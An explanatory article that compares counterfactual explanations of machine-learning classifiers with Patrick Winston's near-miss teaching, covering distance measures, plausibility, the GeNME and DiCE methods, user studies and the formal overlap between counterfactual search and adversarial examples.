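# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers as the reverse of teaching with near misses

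## What are a near miss and a counterfactual explanation?

A classifier is a trained function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "refuse", or a photograph to "cat" or "dog". A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual for short, explains one such decision by giving a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier assigns to a different, specified class. A person whose loan application failed might learn that it would have succeeded with a higher income. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for people subject to automated decisions.

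The near miss is the older idea and comes from research on teaching machines. A near miss is an example that does not belong to a concept but differs from a member in very few respects, ideally one. A learner who sees three toy blocks that almost form an arch, and is told that they are not an arch, can work out which detail matters. A counterfactual explanation roughly reverses this process. It starts with a trained classifier and identifies the small difference that would have changed its answer.

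### The arch lesson

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the near miss in his 1970 thesis. His early paper *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* describes the task. A teacher shows the machine a sequence of drawings, some of arches and some of near misses, and the machine has to build an abstract model of an arch from them. The model has to be good enough to recognize arches partly hidden by other objects, and arches of a different size or orientation from those in the lesson.

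Forty years later, Winston (2010) went through the lesson again in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, with an imagined Martian as the pupil. It starts with one genuine arch, made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program works from a network built from the picture, in which each block is a node and each relation is a link. For example, links record that the left and right pillars support the top. The network leaves out the blocks' height and material. Support, contact, colour and shape make up the program's feature vocabulary, the set of properties and relations in which a person or a model describes an input.

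This first network is the program's initial model of an arch. It is a poor model because it doesn't show which features every arch needs and which this arch just happens to have.

The teacher then shows a near miss, the same three blocks with the top no longer resting on the pillars, and tells the program that this is not an arch. The program describes the new arrangement, compares the two networks and finds that the only difference is the missing support links, so their absence must be why this is not an arch. It changes "support" in its model to "must support", and from then on no arrangement without those links will match.

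For the second near miss, the teacher puts the top back and pushes the pillars together. The pillars support the top this time, but the comparison finds a new pair of links for the contact between the pillars. Since the teacher has again said that this is not an arch, the contact must be the reason, and the model now includes the condition that the pillars "must not touch".

The remaining steps use real arches. The teacher shows one with a red top. The model had carried along the information that the top was white, without anyone remarking on it, and the program now widens this to "red or white". Then comes an arch with a blue top. Here the right response depends on the world the pupil lives in. Winston supposes one with only three colours, red, white and blue, in which case the program has seen them all and can let the colour be anything. It keeps the colour link and points it to an "anything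 goes" marker, because deleting the link would throw away the knowledge that colour is free. (The colour steps may belong more to the lecture than to the 1970s laboratory, where the robot's blocks were white.)

The last arch has a wedge on top instead of a brick. Suppose the program has a hierarchy of categories, with bricks and wedges at the bottom, then children's blocks, then toys, then physical objects. It could then generalise to allow any toy, or any physical object, as the top of an arch. Winston's program generalised cautiously, going up only one step, to "brick or wedge".

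Winston concludes from the sequence that near misses always specialise a description and examples always generalise it. Specialising adds a condition, such as "must support" or "must not touch", so that fewer things match. Generalising relaxes a condition, for example by allowing the top to be red as well as white, so that more things match. A teacher needs both, because examples alone would only loosen the pupil's model, and near misses alone would leave the pupil believing that arches have white tops.

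The program learns something definite from every example. Winston contrasts this with methods that need thousands of samples and learn a tiny amount from each. The program learns quickly because the teacher introduces exactly one kind of difference at each step. If the top had been both lying on the ground and blue, the program could not have told whether the support or the colour was wrong. Without a teacher, a program has to search. Winston describes one by Ryszard Michalski, of the University of Illinois, that used the same operations but received all the positive and negative cases at once. It started from one positive case and tried many ways of loosening and tightening the description until it covered the positives and excluded the negatives. Michalski applied it to soybean diseases, and according to Winston its descriptions were better than those in the plant pathology books.

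According to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015), Winston's system required a teacher who knew how the program represented the concept internally and who labelled the near misses as such. The first near miss shows why the teacher had to know the representation. Two support links disappeared, one for each pillar, and the program treated them as one kind of difference occurring twice. If the program had described the blocks by the position of each corner, the same rearrangement would have produced a long list of differences and taught it very little.

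### An explanation that leaves the black box shut

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell came to their proposal through a debate among lawyers, around 2017, over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They held that it contained no legally binding right of that kind. They also saw practical obstacles, since a modern classifier may have millions of internal variables, which nobody can convey to a layperson in a usable form, and companies have an interest in keeping their methods secret.

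They got round this by explaining the decision through the facts about the person that it depended on, without describing how the classifier works inside. In their example, a lender refused an applicant a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have offered one if it had been £45,000. Neither the lender nor the applicant has to know how the classifier combines its inputs, only that this one change would get a different answer.

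Wachter and colleagues set three purposes for an explanation:

- to help a person understand why the decision came out as it did;
- to give grounds for contesting it;
- to show what would have to change for a better result in future, as long as the classifier stays the same.

A single counterfactual can serve the first purpose without serving the third. If it involves a fact that is correct and that the applicant cannot change, the applicant cannot act on it, even if some other fact would have been easy to change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals where possible.

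A counterfactual explanation identifies the variables whose values led a classifier to give a score, and the score it would have given if those variables had had specific other values and the rest had stayed the same. An ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible (philosophers would speak of the closest possible world in which the outcome differs). The explanation is a claim about the classifier, not about how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about somebody's beliefs. If a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn, it is true that he would not trust her if she were not, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a loan classifier may respond to a fact that has no influence on whether anyone repays.

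European judges have since taken up a similar idea. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on a case in which a mobile telephone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data were used in the assessment and how. It added that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result, but that merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

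### Finding the smallest change

For example, a bank might score each loan applicant by adding their income to twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approve anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 10 would score 60 + 2 × 10 = 80, so the bank would refuse the loan.

Each possible applicant is a point on a graph of income against savings. The points that score exactly 100 form a straight line, which passes through an income of 100 with no savings and an income of 60 with savings of 20. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's output changes from one class to another. The applicant's point lies on the refusal side. The target class, which the counterfactual is meant to receive, is "approve", so finding a counterfactual means finding the point nearest to the applicant's that the bank approves.

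With two features a ruler would do. With hundreds of features and a neural network in place of the simple sum, Wachter and colleagues turn the task into the minimisation of a single quantity:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, the applicant with 60 and 10, and x′ is the changed version, the only thing the search can vary. The classifier's output for x′ is f(x′), in this case the score, and y′ is the output wanted, 100. The first part of the formula is therefore the squared gap between the changed applicant's score and the score needed. The second part, d(x, x′), is the distance measure, which defines how large a change is and so which change counts as smallest. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters relative to the distance.

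The two parts conflict. Leaving the applicant alone makes the distance zero but the gap 20, while making the applicant a millionaire gets approval at an enormous distance. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, increase λ and solve again, stopping when the output is close enough to the target. In the invented example, if d is the square of the straight-line distance, a λ of 0.1 leads to an applicant with an income of about 61.3 and savings of 12.7, who scores only 87. The score rises to nearly 97 at a λ of 1 and 99.6 at 10, because a larger λ penalizes missing the target more heavily and so moves the answer closer to the boundary.

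A programmer trains a neural network by holding the data fixed and using a procedure called an optimiser to adjust the network's internal weights until its outputs fit. The search for a counterfactual instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data point. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser capable of training the classifier worked about equally well for this search. Because the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can supply the varied set of counterfactuals that the proposal calls for.

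### The distance measure changes the explanation

The formula doesn't specify the distance d, and the explanation depends heavily on which distance is used. With straight-line distance, the nearest approved point to the applicant is an income of 64 and savings of 18, about 8.9 away. The bank would explain that 4 more in income together with 8 more in savings would have been enough.

If we instead measure distance by adding the changes in income and savings, which is called the Manhattan distance, the previous answer has a distance of 4 + 8 = 12. Leaving income alone and raising savings from 10 to 20 gives a distance of only 10, and no smaller change leads to approval. For the same decision by the same classifier, the bank would then tell the applicant that their savings were too low, without mentioning income.

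This happens because the two measures add up changes differently. Straight-line distance squares the change in each feature, so the first small change to a feature adds very little and each further unit adds more. Spreading the change over several features therefore keeps the distance small. Manhattan distance counts every unit equally, so it is smallest when all the change goes into the feature that raises the score most per unit, which is savings. A counterfactual that changes few features is called sparse, however large each change is. Wachter and colleagues want sparse counterfactuals because people can understand them more easily.

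Instead of the plain Manhattan distance, they suggest, as a starting point, dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data. A thousand pounds of income may not be comparable to a thousand pounds of savings, and years of age and exam points are in different units. To find the typical spread of income, one takes the median income, measures how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A few billionaires in the records would inflate a standard deviation but hardly affect this figure. Suppose the typical spread in the bank's records is 20 for income and 5 for savings. Raising savings by 10 is then a change of two typical spreads, while raising income by 20 is a change of one, so the smallest change is now to income alone.

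| How the change is measured | Nearest approved applicant | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | income 64, savings 18 | both a little too low |
| Total change | income 60, savings 20 | savings too low |
| Total change, scaled by typical spread | income 80, savings 10 | income too low |

All three are true of the classifier, and none is the single real reason for the refusal. Whoever chooses the distance measure decides which one the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues present their measure as a sensible first choice, for others to refine to suit the subject and the task.

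Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the distance measure on records of law students. A small neural network predicts a student's first-year average from race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score. It outputs a number instead of a class, but the search is the same. They searched for changes to a student's record that would make the network predict exactly the average result. With plain squared straight-line distance, the search returned nonsense values for race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black, such as 0.3 for one student and −0.4 for another. Wachter and colleagues then forced race to be either 0 or 1. The search now changed the grades and left the exam score almost alone, because grades span a much narrower range and changing them adds little to the distance. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, it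 returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When the measure allowed for the spread of each feature, the search returned 2.9 and 34.1 for the same student.

The exercise is also relevant to contesting decisions. When race was forced to be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. (Other researchers had used these records because classifiers trained on them show bias.) But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race, since it describes only one of the ways the decision could have gone differently.

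### Plausible and actionable changes

A grade average of 8.4 is wrong because no student has one, and no measure of distance from the starting point captures this. The same problem can arise with the invented bank. Suppose that nearly all its applicants have savings of between a tenth and a quarter of their income. On the sheet of paper they form a narrow band. This band is the data manifold, the small region of all possible inputs in which real examples lie. The rest of the sheet is almost empty, but the classifier still gives an answer there. An applicant with no income and savings of 50 scores exactly 100, and the bank would approve the loan even though it has never seen such an applicant. For photographs, the manifold is a far smaller share of all possible inputs. Wachter and colleagues suspect that changes too faint to notice can flip an image classifier's answer because they move the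 picture slightly outside the "space of real-images".

Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles inputs that really occur, usually in the target class. The three answers for the loan applicant differ in plausibility. An income of 80 with savings of 10 falls inside the band, among people the bank does lend to. An income of 64 with savings of 18 falls just outside it. An income of 60 with savings of 20, the sparse and easily stated answer, is the furthest outside, because few people with that income have saved that much.

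Actionability is separate from plausibility. A counterfactual is actionable if the person concerned could bring about the change, which depends on circumstances that may be missing from both the classifier and the bank's records. Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of counterfactual should take into account, among other things, the individual's capabilities and the mutability of the variables, meaning whether they can change at all. They also suggest calculating a change in income together with a change in career, so that the result describes a situation somebody could be in. The loan applicant might manage to save another £10,000 over a few years but have no prospect of a pay rise of a third. In that case the most plausible of the three counterfactuals is the least useful to the applicant, who could still work towards the least plausible one. If the bank also counted age, a counterfactual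 that made the applicant fifteen years older could be plausible, since the bank lends to many people of that age, but no applicant could act on it.

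## In what sense is one the reverse of the other?

A lesson with near misses and a counterfactual explanation both rely on comparing two similar cases from opposite sides of a boundary, but the participants' roles are reversed.

| | Lesson with near misses | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has the concept at the start | the teacher | the trained classifier |
| Who or what picks the example | the teacher | a search algorithm |
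| Who or what says which side of the boundary it lies on | the teacher | the classifier |
| Who or what must infer what mattered | the learning program | the person reading the explanation |

In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) argue directly for this correspondence. They propose that whatever helps a machine learn a concept also helps a person understand what the machine has learned. They also draw on psychological research suggesting that people explain things best by contrasting them with something similar. For example, a light bulb is easier to explain by comparing it with a candle than with a cat.

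### Finding a near miss for "grandfather"

Rabold and colleagues wrote an algorithm called GeNME to produce such explanations. It works on concepts that a computer has learned by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that takes examples and a list of known facts and produces rules a person can read. Their main example is a family of ten people, with this rule:

grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

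A is a grandfather of B if A is male and is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male, he is a parent of Tom, and Tom is a parent of Kate.

GeNME first alters the rule by swapping a term for its opposite. With "female" in place of "male", the rule describes a female parent of a parent. The algorithm then searches the family for people who fit the altered rule but not the original one, and finds Tom's mother, Jodie. The near miss is that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather, because she is not male. (She is Kate's grandmother.)

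Several pairs of people can fit an altered rule, so GeNME ranks them by degree, the number of names in the original explanation that have to change. Going from Ian, Tom and Kate to Jodie, Tom and Kate changes one name, so the degree is 1. Kate's other grandmother, Lynn, has a degree of 2 because she is related to Kate through Charlie instead of Tom. Swapping "parent" for "child" leads to Mat, Ian's grandson, also at degree 2. Of the 96 pairs in the family that are not a grandfather and grandchild, GeNME identified eight as near misses, and only Jodie and Kate had a degree of 1.

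The ranking matters more in another of their examples, where the concept is a file that the user could safely delete. The algorithm accepted 68 of 80 candidates as near misses of some degree, too many to show a user. Only one, a newer file of the same type in the same folder, had a degree of 1.

GeNME depends on a handwritten list of permitted swaps. Rabold and colleagues considered negating a term instead, but "not large" might mean small or medium, so they ask whoever sets up the system to supply pairs of opposites and specify where each swap applies. For the grandfather rule, the two "parent" conditions have to change together. If the first could change alone, the rule would describe a brother, and Kate's brother Mat would be a near miss of degree 1, the same as her grandmother. The grandmother is therefore the single nearest miss partly because of which swaps the person writing the list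 chose to permit.

GeNME also considers only individuals already in the records. Rabold and colleagues say this is why it produces near misses rather than counterfactuals. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed can construct a loan applicant who never existed, whereas GeNME cannot add a grandmother to a family that has none on record. Its near misses are always real cases, but even the nearest one may be quite far from the example being explained.

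The methods also differ, because GeNME changes the rule and then looks for a case that fits the new rule, while a counterfactual search keeps the classifier fixed and changes the case. GeNME therefore needs a rule that it can read and edit, which a neural network doesn't have.

Still, one result supports the idea of a reversal rather well. Rabold and colleagues also gave the method a finished rule for arches (in their version, a wedge resting on two bricks that do not touch). The nearest miss it found was the same structure with the bricks touching. Winston used essentially the same near miss, the second in his lesson, to teach his program that the bricks must not touch.

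### What people preferred

Rabold and colleagues then asked 73 people, in an online study, which explanations they found helpful. Participants imagined explaining the word "grandfather" to a friend who grew up with different definitions of family relations and, for the arches, playing with building blocks with a five-year-old son. Each concept came with four explanations: the general rule, an example, a near miss and a far miss, which is a non-member that differs in more ways than a near miss does. The far miss for "grandfather" was the grandson.

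Participants chose the more helpful explanation from every possible pair. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for several purposes, including understanding what the concept excludes.

| Explanation | Share of choices, family | Share of choices, arches | Rating for what is excluded, family | Rating for what is excluded, arches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 43% | 30% | 2.95 | 3.25 |
| Example | 37% | 45% | 2.62 | 2.73 |
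| Near miss | 17% | 18% | 4.30 | 3.95 |
| Far miss | 3% | 8% | 3.67 | 3.82 |

Each explanation appeared in half of the pairs, so none could be chosen in more than 50% of them. By that standard, the rule did very well for the family and the example for the arches, while the near miss came third both times. The near miss came first only for showing what a concept excludes, and for the arches its lead over the far miss was small enough to be due to chance.

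Near misses did better when combined with another explanation. When participants chose between pairs of explanations for the arches, they picked an example with a near miss most often (27% of choices), just ahead of the rule with an example (25%). For the family, they clearly preferred the rule with an example. These results fit Winston's view that a pupil needs both examples and near misses.

One rating fits poorly with the proposed correspondence. Participants also judged how helpful each explanation was for understanding why a particular case belongs to the concept, which is close to the purpose of a counterfactual explanation. The near miss scored only 2.49 for the family and 2.74 for the arches, while the example scored 4.70 and 4.27.

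The study measured which explanations people preferred to give, not whether a near miss would have taught the listener anything. The participants were choosing explanations for an imagined friend or child, so their role was closer to a teacher's than a pupil's. They presumably already knew what a grandfather was, and nobody had to classify a new case after reading an explanation.

### A teacher knows something about the pupil

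The table at the start of this section leaves out how the teacher picks an example. Winston describes teaching as a set of covenants between teacher and student, which he calls felicity conditions. One is that the teacher should know what the student already knows. He pictures a student's knowledge as a network that grows outwards, with a moving front between what the student has learned and what comes next. If a mistake concerns something well behind the front, such as a forgotten semicolon, the teacher only gives a reminder. If it concerns something far ahead, the teacher says that the class will get to it later. If it is at the front, the teacher explains something new.

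The teacher should also know how much the student can handle at once. A computer can process all the examples together, but a third grader needs them one at a time. Students have to trust that the teacher is telling the truth.

The student can learn more by relying on these conditions. Winston (1977), in *Learning by Creating and Justifying Transfer Frames*, describes a program that learns from comparisons such as "Robbie is like a fox", where Robbie is a robot. The program has to work out which of the fox's properties the teacher means. It rules out any property that would overwrite what it has already recorded about Robbie, on the assumption that the teacher knows what is recorded and is not trying to change it.

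The covenant also affects what counts as a near miss. *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018), a thesis that Winston supervised, defines a near miss relative to the student's current model of the concept. The example must contradict the model, and a single change to the model must be enough to resolve the contradiction. Barnwell's program learned "revenge" from four examples. By the fourth, it took revenge to be any case in which one person harms another, who harms them back. The teacher then gave it a case in which the second person does the harm accidentally, and said that this was not revenge. The same example would teach the program nothing if repeated, because the model would already exclude it.

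Barnwell also lists things a teacher should avoid, such as using a square as the first example of a rectangle. The student is entitled to assume that any striking feature of an example is there for a reason, so would conclude that a rectangle's sides must all be equal. Barnwell warns that the program is likely to form a wrong model if the teacher breaks the covenant.

Unlike a teacher's choice of example, the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed does not depend on what the reader knows. An applicant who already knows that their income is low may receive a counterfactual about income, when they are puzzled about why their savings didn't make up for it. Readers may also treat the counterfactual as they would a teacher's example, and assume that every detail in it was chosen for their benefit.

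It is less clear how much human learners depend on these conditions. The term "felicity conditions" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on the unspoken conventions of conversation. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) applied it to the classroom and proposed that each lesson should introduce at most one new branch of a procedure. In subtraction, for example, borrowing is one branch, and copying down a digit that has nothing beneath it is another. VanLehn reasoned that students generalise from examples, and that if they had to allow for any number of branches, they could never settle on the right procedure without seeing every possible example.

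Almost all arithmetic textbooks follow this convention, but it did not hold up when VanLehn tested it. *Felicity Conditions for Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) reports two experiments in which a tutor taught children long multiplication, with either one or two new methods per lesson. VanLehn expected the children who met two methods at once to be more confused, but they were not, and they did better on new kinds of problem. A later chapter on the experiments, *Getting Out of Order*, puts the advantage at about a third fewer errors and suggests that it is crucial to learn when each piece of knowledge applies.

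The experiments were small, with 15 children in the first, and each child had a tutor who stepped in after any serious mistake. A person reading a counterfactual explanation usually has no such help. But the result suggests that Winston's rule of one difference at a time may matter more for his program than for people, who may benefit from seeing two contrasts side by side.

### The label comes from the classifier

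When Winston's teacher says that three blocks are not an arch, the teacher is right, but the label on a counterfactual is only the classifier's output, which may be wrong.

This difference isn't visible in the family example, because the rule for "grandfather" is correct. It is obvious in a classifier that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan trained for *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). The classifier was trained on the records of criminal defendants in the United States and predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. It was right for 67% of the people in the test data. It predicted that one African-American woman would reoffend. One of the counterfactuals changed only her race, to Caucasian, and the prediction changed to "won't reoffend".

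This has the form of a perfect near miss, with a single difference and the opposite label. A teacher who used it in a lesson about who reoffends would be teaching a prejudice. But it is valuable as an explanation of the classifier because it is evidence of possible bias, like the changes of race for the law students. The reader has to know whether an example is meant to teach the concept or explain the classifier. The same applies to a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Several of its counterfactuals had the person get married, which should not be read as advice on how to earn more. Mothilal and colleagues think this probably reflects a correlation in the data, in which married people earn more.

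### One difference, but in whose terms?

The number of differences between two cases depends on the features used to describe them, as with the two missing support links in the arch lesson. Going from grandfather to grandson reverses two "parent" conditions, but GeNME counts this as one change because its list of swaps defines it as one. VanLehn found the same difficulty with lessons, since what counts as one new branch depends on how the knowledge is represented.

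According to Winston's 1977 paper, when a near miss differed in several ways, his arch program ranked the differences and took the top one as the reason the example was not an arch. The teacher could therefore use a near miss with a few extra differences, as long as the program's ranking matched the teacher's idea of what mattered.

In a lesson, the teacher has to choose examples that are one step apart in the pupil's vocabulary. In a counterfactual explanation, the change is small in the classifier's vocabulary, which may differ from the reader's. The two vocabularies match fairly well for income and savings, but not for a photograph, because the classifier receives the brightness and colour of each pixel. A person sees taking the top off an arch as one change, but it alters thousands of those values.

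### A set of counterfactuals instead of a sequence of lessons

Each example in Winston's lesson builds on what the program learned from the one before. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method developed by Mothilal and colleagues, instead returns several counterfactuals at once, as Wachter and colleagues recommended.

To get a set of k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, for an input x, DiCE minimises:

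(1/k) × Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) × Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first term is the average penalty for missing the target class y. Unlike the squared gap that Wachter and colleagues used, this penalty falls to zero once the classifier's output is safely on the right side, so going further brings no reward. The second term is the average distance from the original input, and the third rewards diversity. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much distance and diversity count.

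K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual. Each entry is the similarity of two counterfactuals, calculated as 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is the table's determinant. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, det(K) is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

In the invented bank example, the applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 10. For numerical features, DiCE measures distance by dividing each change by the feature's typical spread (here, 20 for income and 5 for savings) and averaging the results. Raising income to 80 therefore gives a distance of 0.5, and raising savings to 20 gives a distance of 1. If only distance mattered, DiCE could return the income answer twice. But the two answers are 1.5 apart, so their similarity is 0.4 and their diversity is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. With the weights that Mothilal and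 colleagues chose, 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity, repeating the income answer scores 0.25 and the mixed pair scores about −0.47. Lower scores are better, so DiCE gives the applicant both the income answer and the savings answer.

Making counterfactuals more diverse moves them further from the original input, and they can stop being near misses in Winston's sense. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job, DiCE returned four ways of earning more than $50,000. One changed her age to 65, her sex to male, her education to a master's degree and her marital status to married. Each of the four changed at least three features. Winston's program could not have drawn a firm conclusion from any of them, and a human reader has to compare the four to guess which changes mattered.

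Mothilal and colleagues tested whether such a set conveys the decision boundary, using a simple learning program in place of a person. The program stores the original input and the counterfactuals with their classes, then gives each new case the class of the nearest stored case. They generated 1,000 random cases at a time within a fixed distance of the original input and checked how often the program agreed with the classifier.

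They compared the learner with LIME, an established method that explains a decision by fitting a simple weighted sum to the classifier's behaviour around the input. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the cases in the target class without many false alarms. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the closest set of test cases, the learner scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19, although the learner used only five stored cases and LIME used 5,000 samples. The learner also beat LIME in most of the other comparisons, but it scored lower on one set of loan data when it had ten counterfactuals.

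This learner may not represent a person well. It places the boundary halfway between the original input and the counterfactual. If it is told that an income of 64 and savings of 18 would just have been enough for the bank's applicant, it concludes that the bank approves anyone who scores more than 90, when the real threshold is 100. A person who knows that a counterfactual is the smallest sufficient change would put the boundary at the counterfactual. But the learner compares every feature without effort or error, and a person looking at four altered profiles may not.

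The test also gave little support to the idea that diverse counterfactuals help teach the boundary. On most of the data, the learner did about as well with counterfactuals from methods that did not aim for diversity, and two counterfactuals seemed to be nearly enough. DiCE's main advantage was that it could still find distinct, valid counterfactuals when the other methods ran out of them. Mothilal and colleagues regarded an experiment with people as the real test and left it for future work.

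## Why is the smallest change that flips a classifier often meaningless to a person?

A counterfactual search keeps the total change to the input small, as measured by its distance function, but a person who asks what made the difference expects a change to something recognisable. One change can usually meet both requirements when the inputs are income and savings, but usually not when they are hundreds of pixels.

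### A digit made of 784 pixels

A hypothetical classifier tells handwritten 3s from 9s. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and labels the image a 9 if the total reaches a threshold. For one image of a 3, the total is 2 below the threshold.

Moving a single pixel by 0.05 changes the score by 0.0025, which is almost nothing. But if all 784 pixels move by about 0.051, each in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.051, or about 2, and the answer becomes "9". A person would still see the same 3, at most with a faint grain. (This assumes that every pixel has room to move. If half of them are already as dark or as bright as they can be, the other half have to move by about 0.1.)

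The faint grain is the smallest possible change by straight-line distance, at about 1.4. The sparse alternative changes 40 pixels all the way from black to white or from white to black, and each raises the score by 0.05. Its straight-line distance is about 6.3. The Manhattan distance is 40 for both changes. A person would notice the 40 pixels, but only as specks scattered over the image.

Neither result looks like a redrawn digit. Suppose a pen stroke of 40 neighbouring pixels would turn this 3 into a passable 9, and 30 of those pixels have weights that favour "9" while the other 10 have weights that count against it. The stroke changes the image as much as the specks do but raises the score by only (30 − 10) × 0.05 = 1, half of what is needed, so a search for the smallest change would never return it.

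The classifier may still be robust to ordinary noise. If each pixel moves by 0.051 up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.07. The grain flips the answer because the direction of each pixel's change is chosen according to the sign of its weight, so the effects add up.

### How small steps leave the data manifold

Handwritten digits vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, size and line thickness. Suppose that 20 independent directions of variation cover all the realistic changes to this 3. The image can also change in 764 other directions, but real digits don't vary in those. A change in a direction unrelated to handwriting would, on average, have less than 3% of its squared length in the 20 realistic directions, so nearly all of it would lead away from real digits.

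The distance measure treats each pixel separately, so it ignores how neighbouring pixels in real images depend on one another because a pen marks them together. The faint grain breaks thousands of these dependencies, each only slightly.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains why a search for the smallest change tends to end where there is little training data. Training images from different classes lie far apart, and the classifier has to assign everything in the nearly empty space between them to one of a few classes. If an input is very close to the original but is classified differently, the training data probably gave no guidance for it. In Freiesleben's view, these nearby images are often realistic but unlike anything in the training data, and completely meaningless images are usually further away.

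This problem affects tables of personal data less because they have fewer features and simpler dependencies between them, and a sparse change leaves most of those dependencies intact. But the problem can occur with only three features, as it did for the law student with a recommended grade average of 8.4.

### One search with two names

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong by human judgement, such as the 3 with the faint grain. Researchers had been producing them since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues made their proposal. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding an adversarial example and finding a counterfactual are formally the same task.

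Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular algorithms give the same result. They compared the search from Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks. DeepFool takes repeated steps straight towards the decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of a penalty and a distance. For a classifier with a linear score and squared straight-line distance, the counterfactual search changes the input by

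δ = m × w / (μ + ‖w‖²)

Here m is the missing score, w is the list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The number μ sets how much distance counts, so a small μ has the same effect as a large λ in the original formula. DeepFool's change is m × w / ‖w‖², the same expression without μ.

For the invented digit, ‖w‖² is 784 × 0.0025 = 1.96, and DeepFool moves each pixel by 2 × 0.05 / 1.96 = 0.051. That is exactly the faint grain. With μ at 0.1, the counterfactual search moves each pixel by 0.049 and stops just short of the boundary. The two altered images are only 0.07 apart, and they coincide as μ approaches zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack also moves the input along w, so it gives the same image if its own weight is m / ‖w‖². (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a specific non-zero μ at which the methods agree, but their formula gives exact agreement only in the limit.)

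They also derived upper bounds on how far apart the results can be, and found no violations in their tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bounds can be very loose. For the digit with μ at 0.1, the bound for DeepFool is about 27. The actual distance is 0.07, and no two images of this size can be more than 28 apart.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared counterfactual search with adversarial attacks, using records of income, bail decisions and credit applications. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then scored how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a neural network trained on the bail data, the rankings from the counterfactual search and DeepFool had an average score of 0.97. The average was 0.93 for the counterfactual search and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

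They also tested a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through a generative model, a model trained to produce new inputs resembling its training data. The two have the same objective if they use the same generative model and are both allowed to change every feature. On the bail data with the neural network, their rankings agreed almost perfectly (1.00), but the first counterfactual search had a similarity of only 0.71 with this attack. The results therefore depended more on whether a method used a generative model than on whether its designers meant it to explain or to attack.

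The counterfactual methods and the attacks were more likely to agree because they all used straight-line distance and could change every feature, including race and age. A sparse search that kept some features fixed would probably have less in common with the attacks. The comparison also covers only which inputs the algorithms return, not whether the classifier's new answers are wrong, so it can't settle Pawelczyk and colleagues' question of whether lenders who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

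### What separates an explanation from an attack?

Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the two differed because the attacks used distance measures that spread small changes over many features, and because the altered images fell outside the space of real ones.

Browne and Swift reject the ideas that adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because their changes are invisible or spread over many pixels, or because the resulting images are impossible. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel, which for most images was enough to make a network give at least one wrong class. That change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. They also note that adversarial images can still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so such images can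 exist in the physical world.

The single pixel is a convincing counterexample. The printed photograph is less convincing, because an image can exist in the world and still be unlike the training data, which is enough to make the classifier's answer unreliable. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance.

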